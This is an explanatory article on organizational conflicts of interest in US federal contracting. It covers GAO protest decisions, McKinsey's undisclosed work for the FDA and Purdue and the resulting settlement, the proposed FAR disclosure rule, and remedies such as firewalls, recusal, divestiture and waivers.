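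GAO has applied this reasoning several times since 2025. In *DirectViz Solutions, LLC* (2025), the Army had given Peraton an order to support its Global Cyber Center, worth $225 million according to Bloomberg Law's *Peraton’s $225 Million Cybersecurity Order Needs Conflict Review* (2025). Peraton was already working for Army Cyber Command under another order. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) explains that the duties under the two orders overlapped, giving Peraton an incentive to assess itself favorably. GAO sustained the protest and told the Army to review the conflict again.

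GAO's *Solutions71, LLC* (December 30, 2025) involved two sister companies, DDC IT Services and Diné Source. The Air Force had given DDC IT Services an $18.2 million order to maintain a mapping system. Diné Source was already advising the Air Force on the same system, and its staff reviewed and tested the maintenance contractor's code. The contracting officer found no conflict because Diné Source compared the code with standard parameters, an independent organization then tested it, and the government gave final approval.

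These safeguards are better than the Drug Enforcement Administration's, and they might have been enough for code testing alone. But Diné Source's contract also required it to track the results of changes to the system and recommend adjustments, which could affect how much work its affiliate had to do. The officer had not considered that task, and GAO sustained the protest on this point. An officer who had started with a complete list of Diné Source's tasks would probably have noticed the problem.

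### Recommending how to spend a budget

Of these cases, the one most like a purchase of AI involved software automation. In 2021 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency hired Deloitte for $16.2 million to study its office processes and recommend improvements. Where software "robots" could take over routine tasks, Deloitte would also choose, supply and maintain the tools. Steel Point, a competitor that had bid $29.6 million, protested, arguing that three of Deloitte's other contracts with the agency created conflicts of interest.

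In one of them, Deloitte was a subcontractor helping the agency decide which information technology to invest in and which to drop. GAO's *Steel Point Solutions, LLC* (2021) called this "a textbook example" of a conflict, because Deloitte could recommend spending on products that it sold. The contracting officer had considered only whether Deloitte would be evaluating its own work, and had decided that it would not. That may have been correct, but GAO explained that impaired objectivity can also arise when a company makes recommendations about products that it or a competitor sells.

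Under the second contract, Deloitte ran security assessments and helped manage the approval process for the agency's information systems, which would include Deloitte's own automation tools. Deloitte had recognized this potential conflict in its proposal, but GAO found no firm commitment from the company to step aside when its tools came up for approval.

The third contract was for human resources management. The new automation center would serve human resources along with finance, security and other offices, so the two jobs had some connection, but GAO considered it "too attenuated" to create a conflict. The agency later waived Deloitte's conflict, and GAO denied a protest against the waiver in a second decision, *Steel Point Solutions, LLC* (December 2021).

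### Obtaining information that rivals lack

A contractor can also gain an unfair advantage through access to information, even if it gives no biased advice. Szeliga divides this information into other companies' proprietary information, source selection information, and other non-public information. Once officers know whose information it is, they need to find out whether it was non-public, whether it would help in the competition, and whether the bidder had access to it.

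Section 9.505-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation deals with proprietary information that a contractor obtains from other companies through its government work. In the laser study, a research firm would normally refuse to show its unpublished results to a competitor, but it may agree when the request comes from an agency that funds research and buys lasers. The regulation calls this using "the leverage of the contract" and requires restrictions to protect the firms and encourage them to share what the agency needs.

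A contractor that sees such information while advising the government must sign an agreement with each company that provides it. The agreement must:

- protect the information from unauthorized use or disclosure for as long as it remains proprietary;
- prevent the contractor from using it for any purpose other than the one for which the company provided it.

The contracting officer must obtain copies of the confidentiality agreements between the adviser and the other companies and make sure both sides have properly executed them. A general promise of confidentiality to the agency is not enough, because the other companies would not be parties to it.

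Under these agreements, the company in the laser example may keep selling lasers to the government, so it is treated much more leniently than a company that writes complete specifications. The promise not to use what it learned is hard to enforce. An engineer who has read about a rival's failed experiments will avoid repeating them, perhaps without remembering why. If the study and the product are very close, an officer should consider whether the agreements are enough or whether to keep the people who worked on the study out of later design work.

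The restrictions do not cover information that a company supplied voluntarily without limits on its use, or that was available elsewhere without restriction. Companies can also obtain a rival's secrets through marketing consultants, the independent advisers who help them prepare offers. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, contractors should check that these consultants have not given them an unfair advantage. Routine legal, accounting and engineering services do not count as marketing consulting.

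*Solutions71* shows how GAO decides whether information was useful. An engineer received an email with a proposal from Solutions71, including its detailed prices, before she left the Air Force in June 2022. DDC IT's parent company hired her in 2024, and she helped write DDC IT's winning offer. She said she did not recall seeing any non-public information about the program.

GAO accepted that she might have read the proposal but still denied this part of the protest. The 2022 proposal was for moving the mapping system to the cloud, while the new order was for maintaining it afterwards. The Air Force had compared the two jobs and found they needed different kinds of staff at different rates. None of the nine eligible bidders for the new order had proposed a cloud architect, for example, so Solutions71's old price for one was of little use.

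Solutions71 also complained about Diné Source, whose staff had attended meetings on the mapping system and suggested what experience and certifications the new contractor should have. GAO agreed that this information might have been useful in preparing a bid. But DDC IT stated in writing that its proposal team had no contact with Diné Source, and Solutions71 had no evidence to the contrary. GAO therefore denied that claim too.

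As a result, GAO treated the same two affiliates as one company when assessing biased judgment and as separate companies when assessing access to information. It had good reason to, because Diné Source's advice could benefit its parent even if the two subsidiaries never spoke, but what it learned could help DDC IT's bid only if someone passed it on. However, the evidence that nobody did came from DDC IT itself, and a protester is unlikely to find out what two affiliates told each other. An officer investigating such a claim should ask for more than the company's word, such as records of who worked on the proposal.

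GAO reached the opposite result when Aetna won a $16.7 billion contract from Tricare, the successor to the health program in the 1995 case. Stars and Stripes reported that Aetna had hired a former Tricare chief of staff to help draft its proposal. He had seen proprietary information about the rival bidder, Health Net, before leaving the government, and while working for Aetna he still had access to sensitive documents through his old Tricare email account.

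### Telling a conflict from speculation

GAO expects anyone who alleges a conflict to present "hard facts" showing that the conflict exists, and it then presumes the harm. In *Aetna*, it rejected the argument that there were no hard facts because nobody had shown that the consultants were biased. A contract that gives a company something to judge, and evidence that the company earns money from the outcome, are usually enough. In the January 2006 decisions, GAO found much of the evidence about ITT's business on the company's own website.

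Claims tend to fail when the link between the advice and the income has too many steps, or when one end of it is missing:

- In GAO's *L-3 Services, Inc*, the claim of impaired objectivity depended on a relationship between the winner's subcontractor and a firm that had been its prime contractor on an earlier order. GAO found the link too attenuated.
- In a case involving Trident Vantage Systems, described in PubKGroup's *Agency Failed to Consider Proposed Efficiencies Before Making Upward Cost Adjustment*, the winner had an affiliate working for the same agency, but the affiliate did not evaluate or test the winner's products.
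- In a protest by Solers, a company that helped an agency evaluate proposals was also the winner's partner on other contracts. PubKGroup's *Partnership Between Awardee and Company Advising Agency on Evaluation* reports that GAO found no impermissible conflict.

The *Solers* ruling is difficult to reconcile with *Nortel*. The adviser in *Solers* could expect some goodwill from its partner, and SRA in *Nortel* could expect to keep its customer's goodwill, but only SRA's interest counted as a conflict. SRA, however, would have been reviewing its own designs, while the adviser in *Solers* was reviewing another company's proposal. Unlike Lewin-VHI's affiliate in *Aetna*, the *Solers* adviser's affiliate was also not due to receive part of the contract. An officer should therefore take a vague interest such as goodwill more seriously when a company is judging its own work, and look for a direct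 payment when it is judging another company's.

The standard for making an agency investigate a possible conflict is lower than that for proving one. In *Solutions71*, GAO told the Air Force to examine Diné Source's duties properly, but the agency could still find no conflict if it documented why. The law firm Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026) lists that decision as the third successful protest over impaired objectivity in about six months, after DirectViz and a protest by Castro & Company. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an employee of the winning company in Castro's case worked as a contract specialist at the Federal Election Commission, close to the official who chose the winner.

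Protesters don't always succeed with facts like these. In GAO's *Island Creek Associates, LLC* (2025), a losing bidder for a Navy helicopter support order complained about the winner's subcontractor, Precise Systems, which already held the work. According to Pillsbury, the bidder argued that Precise had seen proprietary information and benefited from the involvement of a senior Navy official married to one of its employees. GAO rejected every claim, weeks before it ruled for Solutions71.

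Officers also need hard facts before they exclude a company. The Navy removed AT&T from a 2008 competition for work that included analyzing the security of computer networks, reasoning that AT&T would be evaluating its own products. AT&T replied that the Navy did not subscribe to its network services. GAO's *AT&T Government Solutions, Inc* (2008) overturned the exclusion, in part because the Navy had never considered whether AT&T would be in a position to evaluate anything it sold.

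## Getting conflicts disclosed before award

A contracting officer can get information about a company from government records, public sources or the company itself. Only the company has a full list of its clients, and it may lose the contract by disclosing that list.

### The official's own search

The contracting officer is responsible for finding conflicts, with help from lawyers and technical specialists. Under section 9.506 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an officer who needs information about likely bidders should first look within the government and in other readily available sources. Government sources are the files and staff of the contracting office, other contracting offices, and the offices that administer, audit and finance contracts. Outside sources include trade and financial journals, credit rating services and business directories.

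If the search points to a significant potential conflict, the officer must write an analysis that recommends a response. The chief of the contracting office must approve the analysis before the officer issues the solicitation.

This kind of search works fairly well for manufacturers. The border agency could have learned from Northgate's catalog that the company makes detectors, just as GAO learned about ITT's products from ITT's website. Searching works badly for consulting firms, because their conflicts come from their clients. McKinsey & Company, one of the largest management consulting firms, does not publish its clients' names or the advice it gives them. Another contracting office might know about the firm's government work, but probably not about its private work.

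Officers also have some reason not to ask for more information. Under section 9.504, they should avoid "burdensome information requirements", and they need to document their judgment formally only when there is a substantive issue. If an officer asks few questions and finds nothing, the file may not show whether anyone checked for conflicts.

### What bidders must disclose today

The FAR has no standard clause that requires bidders to disclose organizational conflicts. Contracting officers are supposed to write their own provisions, and the three agencies that issue the FAR acknowledged in the Federal Register that it gives officers no text to start from. Disclosure requirements therefore depend on the agency and the contract. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, for example, have clauses that require contractors to report conflicts they discover after award.

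Contractors also have a more general duty to report wrongdoing after it occurs. Schwabe (2025) explains that, under Part 3 of the FAR, the government may suspend or debar a contractor that knowingly fails to report credible evidence of certain federal crimes or of a violation of the civil False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money. A company that falsely certified that it had no conflict might have to report itself under this rule, but an undisclosed conflict might not trigger the duty if the company made no false statement.

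### McKinsey's work for the FDA and Purdue

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on a warranty from McKinsey. In a contract covering ten projects, the firm warranted that, to the best of its knowledge, there were "no relevant facts or circumstances" that would give rise to an organizational conflict of interest. It also agreed to tell the contracting officer immediately, in writing, about any facts that might cause a reasonably prudent person to question its impartiality.

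During the same years, McKinsey was advising Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), an interim report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, found that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid manufacturers on related topics, some of them at the same time. The FDA had paid McKinsey more than $140 million since 2008, including $40 million from the center that approves new drugs. Purdue and its affiliates hired the firm for at least 75 projects between 2004 and 2019.

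The staff described several overlaps in detail:

- In 2009, a consultant worked on a project that advised Purdue to "defend against strict treatment by the FDA" in an opioid safety program. Two years later, McKinsey assigned the same consultant to a project in the FDA office that oversaw parts of that program.
- In 2011, at least four consultants on a $1.8 million FDA drug safety contract were also working for Purdue. One Purdue project involved writing "scripts" for a meeting with the FDA about the safety of OxyContin for children.
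- In 2017, a partner began work on a $2.7 million contract to modernize the FDA's Office of New Drugs. The partner was also advising Purdue on two drugs, one of which Purdue would soon submit to that office.

One of the committee's best-known figures may be wrong. Its summary refers to 37 FDA contracts staffed by at least one consultant who was working for Purdue at the time or had done so earlier. But 37 is also the total number of FDA projects for which McKinsey supplied staffing lists, out of 76 contracts in federal spending data. Either every project on the lists had such a consultant, or the committee confused the two numbers. The count of 22 consultants doesn't have this problem, but it may be too low because the lists covered fewer than half of the contracts.

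McKinsey also used its government work to sell to Purdue. In 2014, a partner wrote to Purdue's chief executive that the firm's value was based on "who we know and what we know", and said the FDA had been a client for more than five years. Less than a week later, McKinsey confirmed several new projects at Purdue.

#### What the FDA was told

In October 2021, the FDA told a group of senators that it was not aware of any disclosures by McKinsey under the ten contracts with specific conflict-of-interest language. The agency had learned about the firm's opioid clients from news reports earlier that year. It said it "relies on the contractor to assess and report" potential conflicts.

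McKinsey replied that its proposals often mentioned its experience with the pharmaceutical industry. The committee's staff considered these mentions too vague to assess a conflict, and their example supports this. A 2019 proposal included a two-page biography of a partner who had led a team developing "an abuse-deterrent technology for opioid analgesics" for an unnamed company. The biography did not mention his many projects for Purdue or that he had worked for Purdue and the FDA at the same time. Still, the proposal did mention an opioid client, and FDA officials could have asked who it was.

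McKinsey's own conflict policy covered any interest that would cause a reasonable person who knew the facts to question the firm's impartiality. McKinsey was to report any such conflict to the contracting officer unless it could avoid the conflict internally. The policy also called for the firm to "minimize the scope of disclosures to what is absolutely necessary".

McKinsey's main defense, in its *Statement on report by the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022), was that its FDA work dealt with organization, business processes and technology, and that it had not advised on regulatory decisions or specific drugs. That may explain why its consultants saw no conflict, but it doesn't remove the need to disclose one. GAO rejected a similar argument about ITT's advice on spectrum policy. How the FDA organizes its drug safety monitoring can likewise affect a company whose drugs it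 monitors.

The committee's staff also wrote that McKinsey appeared to have violated subpart 9.5. This claim is weaker than their claim that McKinsey broke the disclosure terms of its contracts, because the subpart mostly places duties on contracting officers.

### The December 2024 settlement

In December 2024, McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations. Most of the case concerned its advice on selling OxyContin, but a smaller part involved the Sentinel Initiative, the FDA's program for monitoring the safety of drugs and other medical products.

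The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024) includes a statement of facts that McKinsey accepted as true. In March 2014, while seeking work on Sentinel, the firm told the FDA that its policy was to serve clients with conflicting interests. It said it would avoid conflicts by keeping consultants who served the FDA off any "competitively sensitive project" afterwards, typically for two years. The FDA awarded McKinsey the first Sentinel contract that June.

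In December 2015, a consultant who had co-led the Sentinel work met Purdue's head of research about a possible new drug that, if approved, would have been subject to monitoring under Sentinel. In May 2016, a colleague suggested offering Purdue the expertise of a consultant on the project, whose knowledge of Sentinel "would be v[ery] useful for them in opioids". McKinsey gave the FDA its final assessment in September 2017. Less than four months later, a co-leader of the project was at Purdue's headquarters advising on cost cuts in areas including data management and regulatory compliance.

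McKinsey admitted that it had not told the FDA about any of this, but it still maintains that the Purdue projects were not competitively sensitive. In *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Brian Boynton Delivers Remarks*, Boynton said that they were. The parties settled without resolving the point, and the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* is not an admission of liability.

About $323 million of the $650 million settled two civil claims, one that McKinsey had misled the FDA and the other that it had caused false claims for OxyContin to be submitted to federal health programs. The agreement doesn't divide the sum between them, but the OxyContin claim probably accounts for most of it, since the FDA had paid only about $5.1 million for the Sentinel work.

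The government based its FDA claim on McKinsey's promise about staffing. Such a promise is easier to check than a warranty that no conflict exists, because officials can compare it with a list of names and dates. But McKinsey itself decided which projects were competitively sensitive, and the promise covered individual consultants, although the financial interest, as in *Aetna*, belonged to the firm.

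### What Congress ordered

After the committee's staff published their findings, House members questioned McKinsey's global managing partner about whether the firm had told the FDA about Purdue. According to the Pink Sheet's *Will US FDA Change Its Conflict Of Interest Policies*, the FDA said it did not expect to give McKinsey more contracts until the investigations ended.

Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act that December. One situation it singles out closely matches the McKinsey case: a consulting firm lets the same employees work at the same time for a regulatory agency and for a private client that the agency regulates.

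Besides the definitions and examples it requires, the act directs the FAR Council to:

- provide clauses that require contractors to disclose information relevant to potential conflicts and that limit their future contracts;
- let agencies tailor those clauses to their own risks;
- let contracting officers take account of a company's professional standards and internal procedures;
- require agencies to update their conflict procedures and reassess them periodically.

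The third item could help a firm like McKinsey, which had a detailed written policy. But under the 2025 proposal, having such standards or procedures would not by itself count as mitigation.

### The January 2025 proposal

The proposal would define all three types of conflict and include affiliates in each definition. That would fill the gap on affiliates in section 9.505-3.

The definition of impaired objectivity would cover "financial or other interests", which is broad enough to include the concern about performance ratings in *Nortel*. The definitions of the other two types are narrower. Biased ground rules would arise only from work under a government contract, so free advice would not count. Unequal access would cover only information that came directly or indirectly from the government, so a company could still use what it learned from its own market research or private business contacts.

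#### Disclosing commercial clients

The most useful change would require the officer to name in the solicitation any companies or industries with which the contract could create conflicts, especially when buying advice or help with policy or enforcement. Bidders would then have to disclose their relationships with those companies or industries. For the Sentinel contract, the officer could have written "manufacturers of prescription drugs". McKinsey would then have had to disclose its work for Purdue even if it believed there was no conflict, and the FDA would have decided whether there was one.

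Several of the proposal's examples concern clients of this kind. A contractor may have a conflict if it:

- advises a regulator while working for a company that the agency regulates;
- helps an agency implement a law while helping industry comply with it;
- supports an agency's enforcement work while assisting the parties it is pursuing;
- helps write policies that may later apply to the contractor or its affiliates.

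In the first example, a conflict is "more likely" if the same employees serve both clients, but it is still possible if different employees do. Another covers researchers with ties to a foreign entity that wants an advantage in the field they are studying.

#### Duties before and after award

A bidder would have to disclose any unexpired restrictions on its future contracts, and any interests that could create a conflict, including those of affiliates and potential subcontractors. It would also have to explain how it planned to deal with a conflict and state that, to the best of its knowledge, it had disclosed everything relevant. In a separate statement, it would report whether it or an affiliate had seen information that could give it an unfair advantage.

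After award, the contractor would have five days to report a conflict it identified or a change in the facts it had disclosed. Many subcontractors would have the same duty, but not those supplying commercial products or services.

#### Problems with the proposal

Consulting firms would probably find the exception for confidential information too narrow. A bidder could withhold facts only while disclosing them would break the law, for example securities law during a merger negotiation. A promise of secrecy to a client would not be enough. That seems right for advice to a regulator, since otherwise any firm could avoid disclosure by signing confidentiality agreements. But the rule would still force some firms either to ask clients for permission to disclose or not to bid.

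The estimated burden also looks low. The agencies expected 1,781 companies to file 3,562 pre-award disclosures a year, at one hour each. A small firm might finish a disclosure in an hour, but a firm with hundreds of clients and several affiliates could need that long to decide whom to ask about conflicts.

The proposal would exempt contracts at or below the simplified acquisition threshold, the dollar limit for using simpler purchasing procedures. It might well exempt Northgate's contract to write a test, even though that contract would shape the purchase of two thousand detectors. The agencies saw this gap and asked for comments on whether to apply the rule to small contracts that lead to larger ones.

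The proposal would also have officers look first at the bidder's answers, which they could rely on unless they had conflicting information. If they suspected an omission, they could check government files, company websites, trade journals and annual reports. Officers would get much better information from a candid bidder but have less protection against one that isn't. The FDA relied on its contractor for more than a decade and heard nothing that made it suspicious. Even if a rule like this takes effect, officers should still do the search in section 9.506.

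#### What became of it

Comments on the proposal were due on March 17, 2025, a month before the order to simplify the whole FAR. Mondaq's *FAR Agenda Narrows with CUI and OCI Rules Moving Forward* reports that the administration then removed more than half of the FAR rules from its regulatory agenda but kept this one. The September agenda in the Federal Register (2025) still listed it as open.

The new subpart has not become law. In June 2026, the FAR Council published its formal proposal for Part 3, where the subpart was supposed to go. The changes described in Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* (2026) do not include it and mostly concern how agencies handle information that companies have marked as proprietary. For now, officers who want better disclosure have to ask for it themselves.

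### Questions to put to a bidder

Contracting officers can include questions about conflicts in solicitations under the current rules, because FAR subpart 9.5 leaves the wording of solicitation provisions to them. They should ask companies for facts and judge for themselves whether a conflict exists. A company asked "Do you have a conflict of interest?" can answer no in good faith because it sees its own work as harmless.

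| Question | Sign of an incomplete answer |
|---|---|
| Which companies in the affected industry have paid you or your affiliates in the past three years, and for what? | It mentions experience in the industry but names no clients |
| How much is each relationship worth, and when does it end? | It gives no amounts, like the document that officials relied on in *Aetna* |
| Who will work on this contract, and whom else do they serve? | Biographies refer to "a pharmaceutical company" |
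| What related work are you seeking now? | It lists only signed contracts |
| What does your conflict policy prohibit, and who applies it? | Key terms are undefined, or the policy applies "typically" |
| Which owners, directors and officers do you share with affiliates? | It covers officers but not directors |
| What non-public government information have you or your affiliates seen that bears on this purchase? | It covers only the team writing the proposal |
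| What have you left out, and why? | A firm that keeps its client list secret says "nothing" |

The officer can check some answers easily, starting with the company's advertising to private clients, which may promote industry ties that its proposal plays down. The officer can also ask other contracting offices whether the company gave them the same list of affiliates, and compare the people named in the proposal with those who later do the work.

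If a firm says it has promised a client secrecy, the officer can ask it to get the client's permission or to describe the work without naming the client. The description should cover what the client sells, what the firm advises it on and how much the client pays. If the firm refuses to give even an anonymous description, the officer has no basis for concluding that there is no conflict and should record that in the file.

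The officer should also ask again before each new order and whenever key staff change. The Sentinel co-leader met with Purdue eighteen months after the FDA awarded the first contract, so even an honest list of that consultant's clients in June 2014 would not have revealed the meeting.

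## Choosing and defending a remedy

After finding a conflict, the contracting officer can resolve it, refuse the company the contract, or ask a senior official to waive the rule. Refusal is meant to be rare. Section 9.504 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the officer to award the contract to the apparent winner unless the conflict cannot be avoided or mitigated.

### The procedure in order

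Sections 9.504, 9.506 and 9.507 together give this sequence:

1. The officer decides whether the purchase involves a significant potential conflict. If it does, the officer writes an analysis with a recommended response, and drafts a notice for the solicitation and, where needed, a clause for the contract.
2. The chief of the contracting office, or a more senior official if the agency has named one, weighs the benefits and drawbacks for the government and for likely bidders. That official approves, changes or rejects the recommendation in writing.
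3. The officer issues the solicitation with the notice and any proposed clause. The notice describes the conflict as the officer sees it and the proposed limit on the winner's later work, and tells bidders whether they may negotiate the terms.
4. Bidders respond, often with mitigation plans, and the officer considers what they add.
5. If the terms are negotiable, the officer settles the final wording of the clause with the winner.
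6. The officer resolves the conflict in line with the approval and awards the contract. An officer who intends to refuse must first tell the company why and give it a reasonable chance to respond.
7. If the conflict remains and the agency still wants the company, the officer requests a waiver and puts the request and the decision in the contract file.

Early notice lets a company choose between advising and selling. If the border agency had announced that whoever wrote the detector test could not sell detectors to the agency, Northgate would have compared a fee of perhaps $80,000 with sales of perhaps $10 million. It would probably have turned down the advisory work.

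Judge Gajarsa (2010), in *PAI Corporation v. United States*, described a significant potential conflict as one that gives a bidder a substantial and unfair advantage through information that others may lack. This description fits unequal access to information, the only type of conflict at issue in the case, but doesn't cover an adviser that wins a contract fairly and then gives biased advice under it. A contracting officer should therefore not rely on it to dismiss a case of impaired objectivity.

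### Matching the remedy to the conflict

| Type of conflict | What usually works | What usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | A firewall in place before the information arrives; giving every bidder the same information | A firewall built after the bid team has the information |
| Biased ground rules | Keeping the company out of the drafting; excluding it from the later purchase | A firewall between the company's drafters and its sales staff |
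| Impaired objectivity | Giving the affected tasks to an independent subcontractor or to agency staff; selling the business that creates the interest | A firewall alone; a general promise of oversight |

A contract that creates two types of conflict may need two remedies. Szeliga describes GAO's 2003 decision in *LEADS*, in which a company was to recommend purchasing strategies to an agency and help administer its contracts. The company's staff would learn things that could help the company in later competitions, and they might also have to assess two contracts that it held. GAO accepted a firewall for the first problem. For the second, the agency agreed to use its own contracting specialists instead of the company's staff.

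### What a firewall can cure

A firewall is a set of procedures and physical barriers that keeps information in one part of a company from reaching another. It works against unequal access because the company gains an unfair advantage only if the information reaches the people preparing its bid. The firewall in *LEADS* combined ongoing training, signed non-disclosure agreements, document controls and audits twice a year.

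A company also has to enforce its firewall. In the first of two *Johnson Controls* decisions in 2001, GAO sustained the protest. Members of the winner's proposal team had asked people on the other side of a subcontractor's firewall for useful information, and one of those people had joined the subcontractor's business manager on a site visit.

By then it was too late to contain the information, so the agency gave all the bidders access to the database, with staff to explain it, and GAO denied the next protest. An agency can do this only with information it is free to share. Disclosing a rival's leaked trade secrets to every bidder would harm the rival further.

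Firewalls do much less to address impaired objectivity, because the company has the same financial interest whoever does the work. GAO reached this conclusion in its 1991 decision in *ICF*, four years before *Aetna*. Even if Northgate put its detector reviewers in a separate building and forbade them to talk to the sales staff, they would still know who paid them, and Northgate would still lose sales if they recommended a rival's model.

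### Giving the affected tasks to someone else

The usual remedy for impaired objectivity is recusal, in which the company steps aside from the tasks its interests could affect. If only a subcontractor has the conflict, the prime contractor can do those tasks itself. In *SC&A* (1996), the Environmental Protection Agency wanted help developing cleanup standards for radioactive sites, and one subcontractor had an affiliate that cleaned up such sites. GAO accepted a plan for the prime contractor or another subcontractor to do the affected work.

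A prime contractor's conflict is harder to handle because a subcontractor may hesitate to criticize the company that hired it. In *Deutsche Bank* (2001), the winner was to manage housing loans for a federal department and had already assessed some of the properties under an earlier contract. It hired a subcontractor to evaluate those properties and report directly to the department, which kept the winner from editing the reports. The subcontractor presumably still depended on the winner for payment and future work. A contracting officer worried about that dependence can hire the evaluator under a separate contract.

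Someone must also identify the affected tasks before work on them starts. Agencies often do this, but in *Epoch Engineering* (1997) GAO let the prime contractor do it. The work was analyzing the noise made by ships and submarines, and a subcontractor built them. Letting the prime contractor identify the tasks was reasonable because it did not share the subcontractor's interest. A company should not be the only judge of which tasks create its own conflicts, as McKinsey's promise to the FDA showed.

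#### When oversight is enough

GAO sometimes lets a company keep the affected work if the government supervises it closely. In *D.K. Shifflet* (1989), a contractor was to evaluate communication plans it had written. Several agency offices would review its surveys and questionnaires, the Office of Management and Budget would give final clearance, and officials would receive the raw data behind its conclusions. GAO found these safeguards sufficient.

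GAO rejected a much vaguer plan in *J&E Associates* (1998). The Army wanted a contractor to advise soldiers on college courses and check tuition bills, and was willing to hire a college. The Army promised to watch for conflicts, but it neither barred the contractor from recommending its own courses nor planned what to do if that happened. GAO pointed out that such oversight could at best find conflicts as they happened.

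A more recent decision is closer to *D.K. Shifflet*. Lockheed Martin protested that another company's objectivity could be impaired by its work under an Air Force contract. The Air Force agreed that this was possible for some activities. According to PubKGroup's *Protester Claimed Another Offeror Had an Impaired Objectivity OCI*, GAO accepted that the agency's later review of the work mitigated the problem. Pillsbury's *GAO Denies Lockheed OCI Protest* lists the controls as design reviews, government oversight, firewalls and public release of information.

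In *Nortel*, by contrast, the Drug Enforcement Administration's final say over decisions did not resolve the conflict, because its officials depended on the contractor's advice. Before relying on oversight, an officer should therefore ask whether agency staff could find a flaw in the advice without the adviser's help. Staff at the border agency could not, because the agency had no detector experts.

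### A worked mitigation plan

Suppose the border agency hires Northgate to advise on all its inspection equipment. The contract has 100 tasks at $10,000 each, for a total of $1 million, and six of them concern detectors. The company proposes this plan:

- An agency engineer will screen every task before assigning it, at a cost of $200 per task.
- Calder Labs, which sells no equipment, will do the detector tasks and send its reports directly to the agency.
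- Each task given to Calder will cost an extra $3,000, because Calder has to learn things that Northgate already knows.
- Northgate will not see Calder's drafts or choose its staff.

Screening costs $20,000 and moving six tasks costs $18,000, so the plan adds $38,000, or just under 4 percent. The alternative is to give the whole contract to a firm that sells no equipment and would charge $1.15 million. Northgate with a plan is cheaper until 44 tasks have to move, when the extra cost reaches $152,000.

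That calculation treats the tasks as separate, but advisory tasks often depend on each other. Suppose each detector task relies on two other studies, such as a traffic forecast and a staffing estimate, and no two detector tasks share a study. If Northgate did those studies, it could influence Calder's conclusions, so Calder has to do them too. Each detector task then takes three tasks away from Northgate.

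| Detector tasks | Extra cost if tasks are separate | Tasks moved if each relies on two studies | Extra cost in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $38,000 | 18 | $74,000 |
| 14 | $62,000 | 42 | $146,000 |
| 15 | $65,000 | 45 | $155,000 |
| 30 | $110,000 | 90 | $290,000 |

With linked tasks, the plan stops being worthwhile at 15 detector tasks. At 30, Northgate would keep only ten tasks, and the agency would be paying a premium for little advice. The threshold depends on prices, but links between tasks would lower it at any price. The plan should therefore set a number of reassigned tasks, perhaps 40 here, at which the agency will consider replacing Northgate.

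GAO has not set a maximum share of conflicted work, and its decisions on ITT suggest that it matters more whether that work can be separated from the rest. GAO accepted subcontracting for the engineering contract, where officials expected conflicts in nearly a third of the work. For the advice on spectrum policy, officials had estimated conflicts in 7.3 percent of the work, but GAO thought the tasks were so interrelated that it was "unrealistic" to expect anyone to identify the conflicted ones in advance and give them to a subcontractor behind a firewall.

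The amount of money at stake also affects how closely GAO looks at a conflict. Szeliga contrasts *Aetna*, where the affiliate's subcontract was worth $183 million, with *SRS Technologies* (1995), where the affected work was worth $150,000 in a $2 billion purchase.

### Excluding a company or selling a business

Once a company has written biased requirements, nothing it does internally will correct them. In 2006, Szeliga found no case that analyzed mitigation of biased ground rules in detail, and doubted that mitigation was possible after the requirements were drafted. The agency can exclude the company from the later purchase, or discard the company's draft and have someone else write a new one.

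A company that wants to avoid exclusion has to act earlier, either by asking for a provision that lets it decline drafting tasks for products it may want to sell, or by stating in its proposal that it will not do such work. The second option is risky because the agency may reject the proposal for not accepting the solicitation's terms.

Exclusion can also supplement a mitigation plan. When Lockheed Martin won a contract to help manage purchasing for Tricare, the military health program, officials accepted its plan for protecting information and barred it from bidding on Tricare's future health care contracts.

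A more drastic remedy is to sell the business that creates the conflict, but the sale has to end the seller's interest completely. In *Greenleaf Construction* (2006), a company was to manage and market houses for the Department of Housing and Urban Development and supervise a closing agent that the company's owner had partly owned. He sold his share, but the buyer was paying in installments. GAO found that the conflict remained because the company could protect those payments by overlooking the agent's poor work or approving its improper invoices.

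The largest sales followed the 2009 act that barred companies from both advising on a major weapon and building it. That November, before the Defense Department had written its rule, Northrop Grumman agreed to sell its advisory unit, TASC, to investors led by the private equity firms General Atlantic and KKR for $1.65 billion. Northrop said it wanted to comply quickly with the new conflict standards. In 2010 Lockheed Martin sold most of its Enterprise Integration Group to the private equity firm Veritas Capital for $815 million, citing the government's growing concern about conflicts of interest.

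SAIC, which advised agencies and also sold them technology, split into two public companies in September 2013. One kept the SAIC name and most of the technical services work, and the other became Leidos. Management expected each to compete for contracts that conflicts of interest had kept the combined company from pursuing.

These deals removed the manufacturer's interest in the advice, and most of the advisers stayed together under new owners. An officer still has to find out what else the buyer owns, because the interests of affiliates count too.

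### Waivers

The head of an agency may waive any general rule or procedure in subpart 9.5 after determining that applying it in a particular situation would not be in the government's interest. A waiver request must be in writing and set out the extent of the conflict. The agency head may delegate the decision no lower than the head of a contracting activity. The Justice Department has delegated it to that level in section 2809.503 of its own supplement.

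Agencies avoided waivers for years, even though GAO often reminded them of the option when it ruled against them (Walsh, 2013, *“Waive” Goodbye to OCIs?*). Walsh thought this might be changing after the Marine Corps responded to an AT&T protest with a waiver in early 2013 and GAO dismissed the protest as academic, meaning there was nothing left to decide.

Waivers are very hard to challenge. GAO checks only whether the waiver is in writing, sets out the extent of the conflict and has the right official's approval. In *MCR Federal* (2010), an agency waived conflicts for two bidders to increase competition. Crowell & Moring's *Challenge To OCI Waiver Falls Short* (2010) quotes GAO as saying it "will not make an independent determination of the matter" when a regulation leaves the decision to agency officials.

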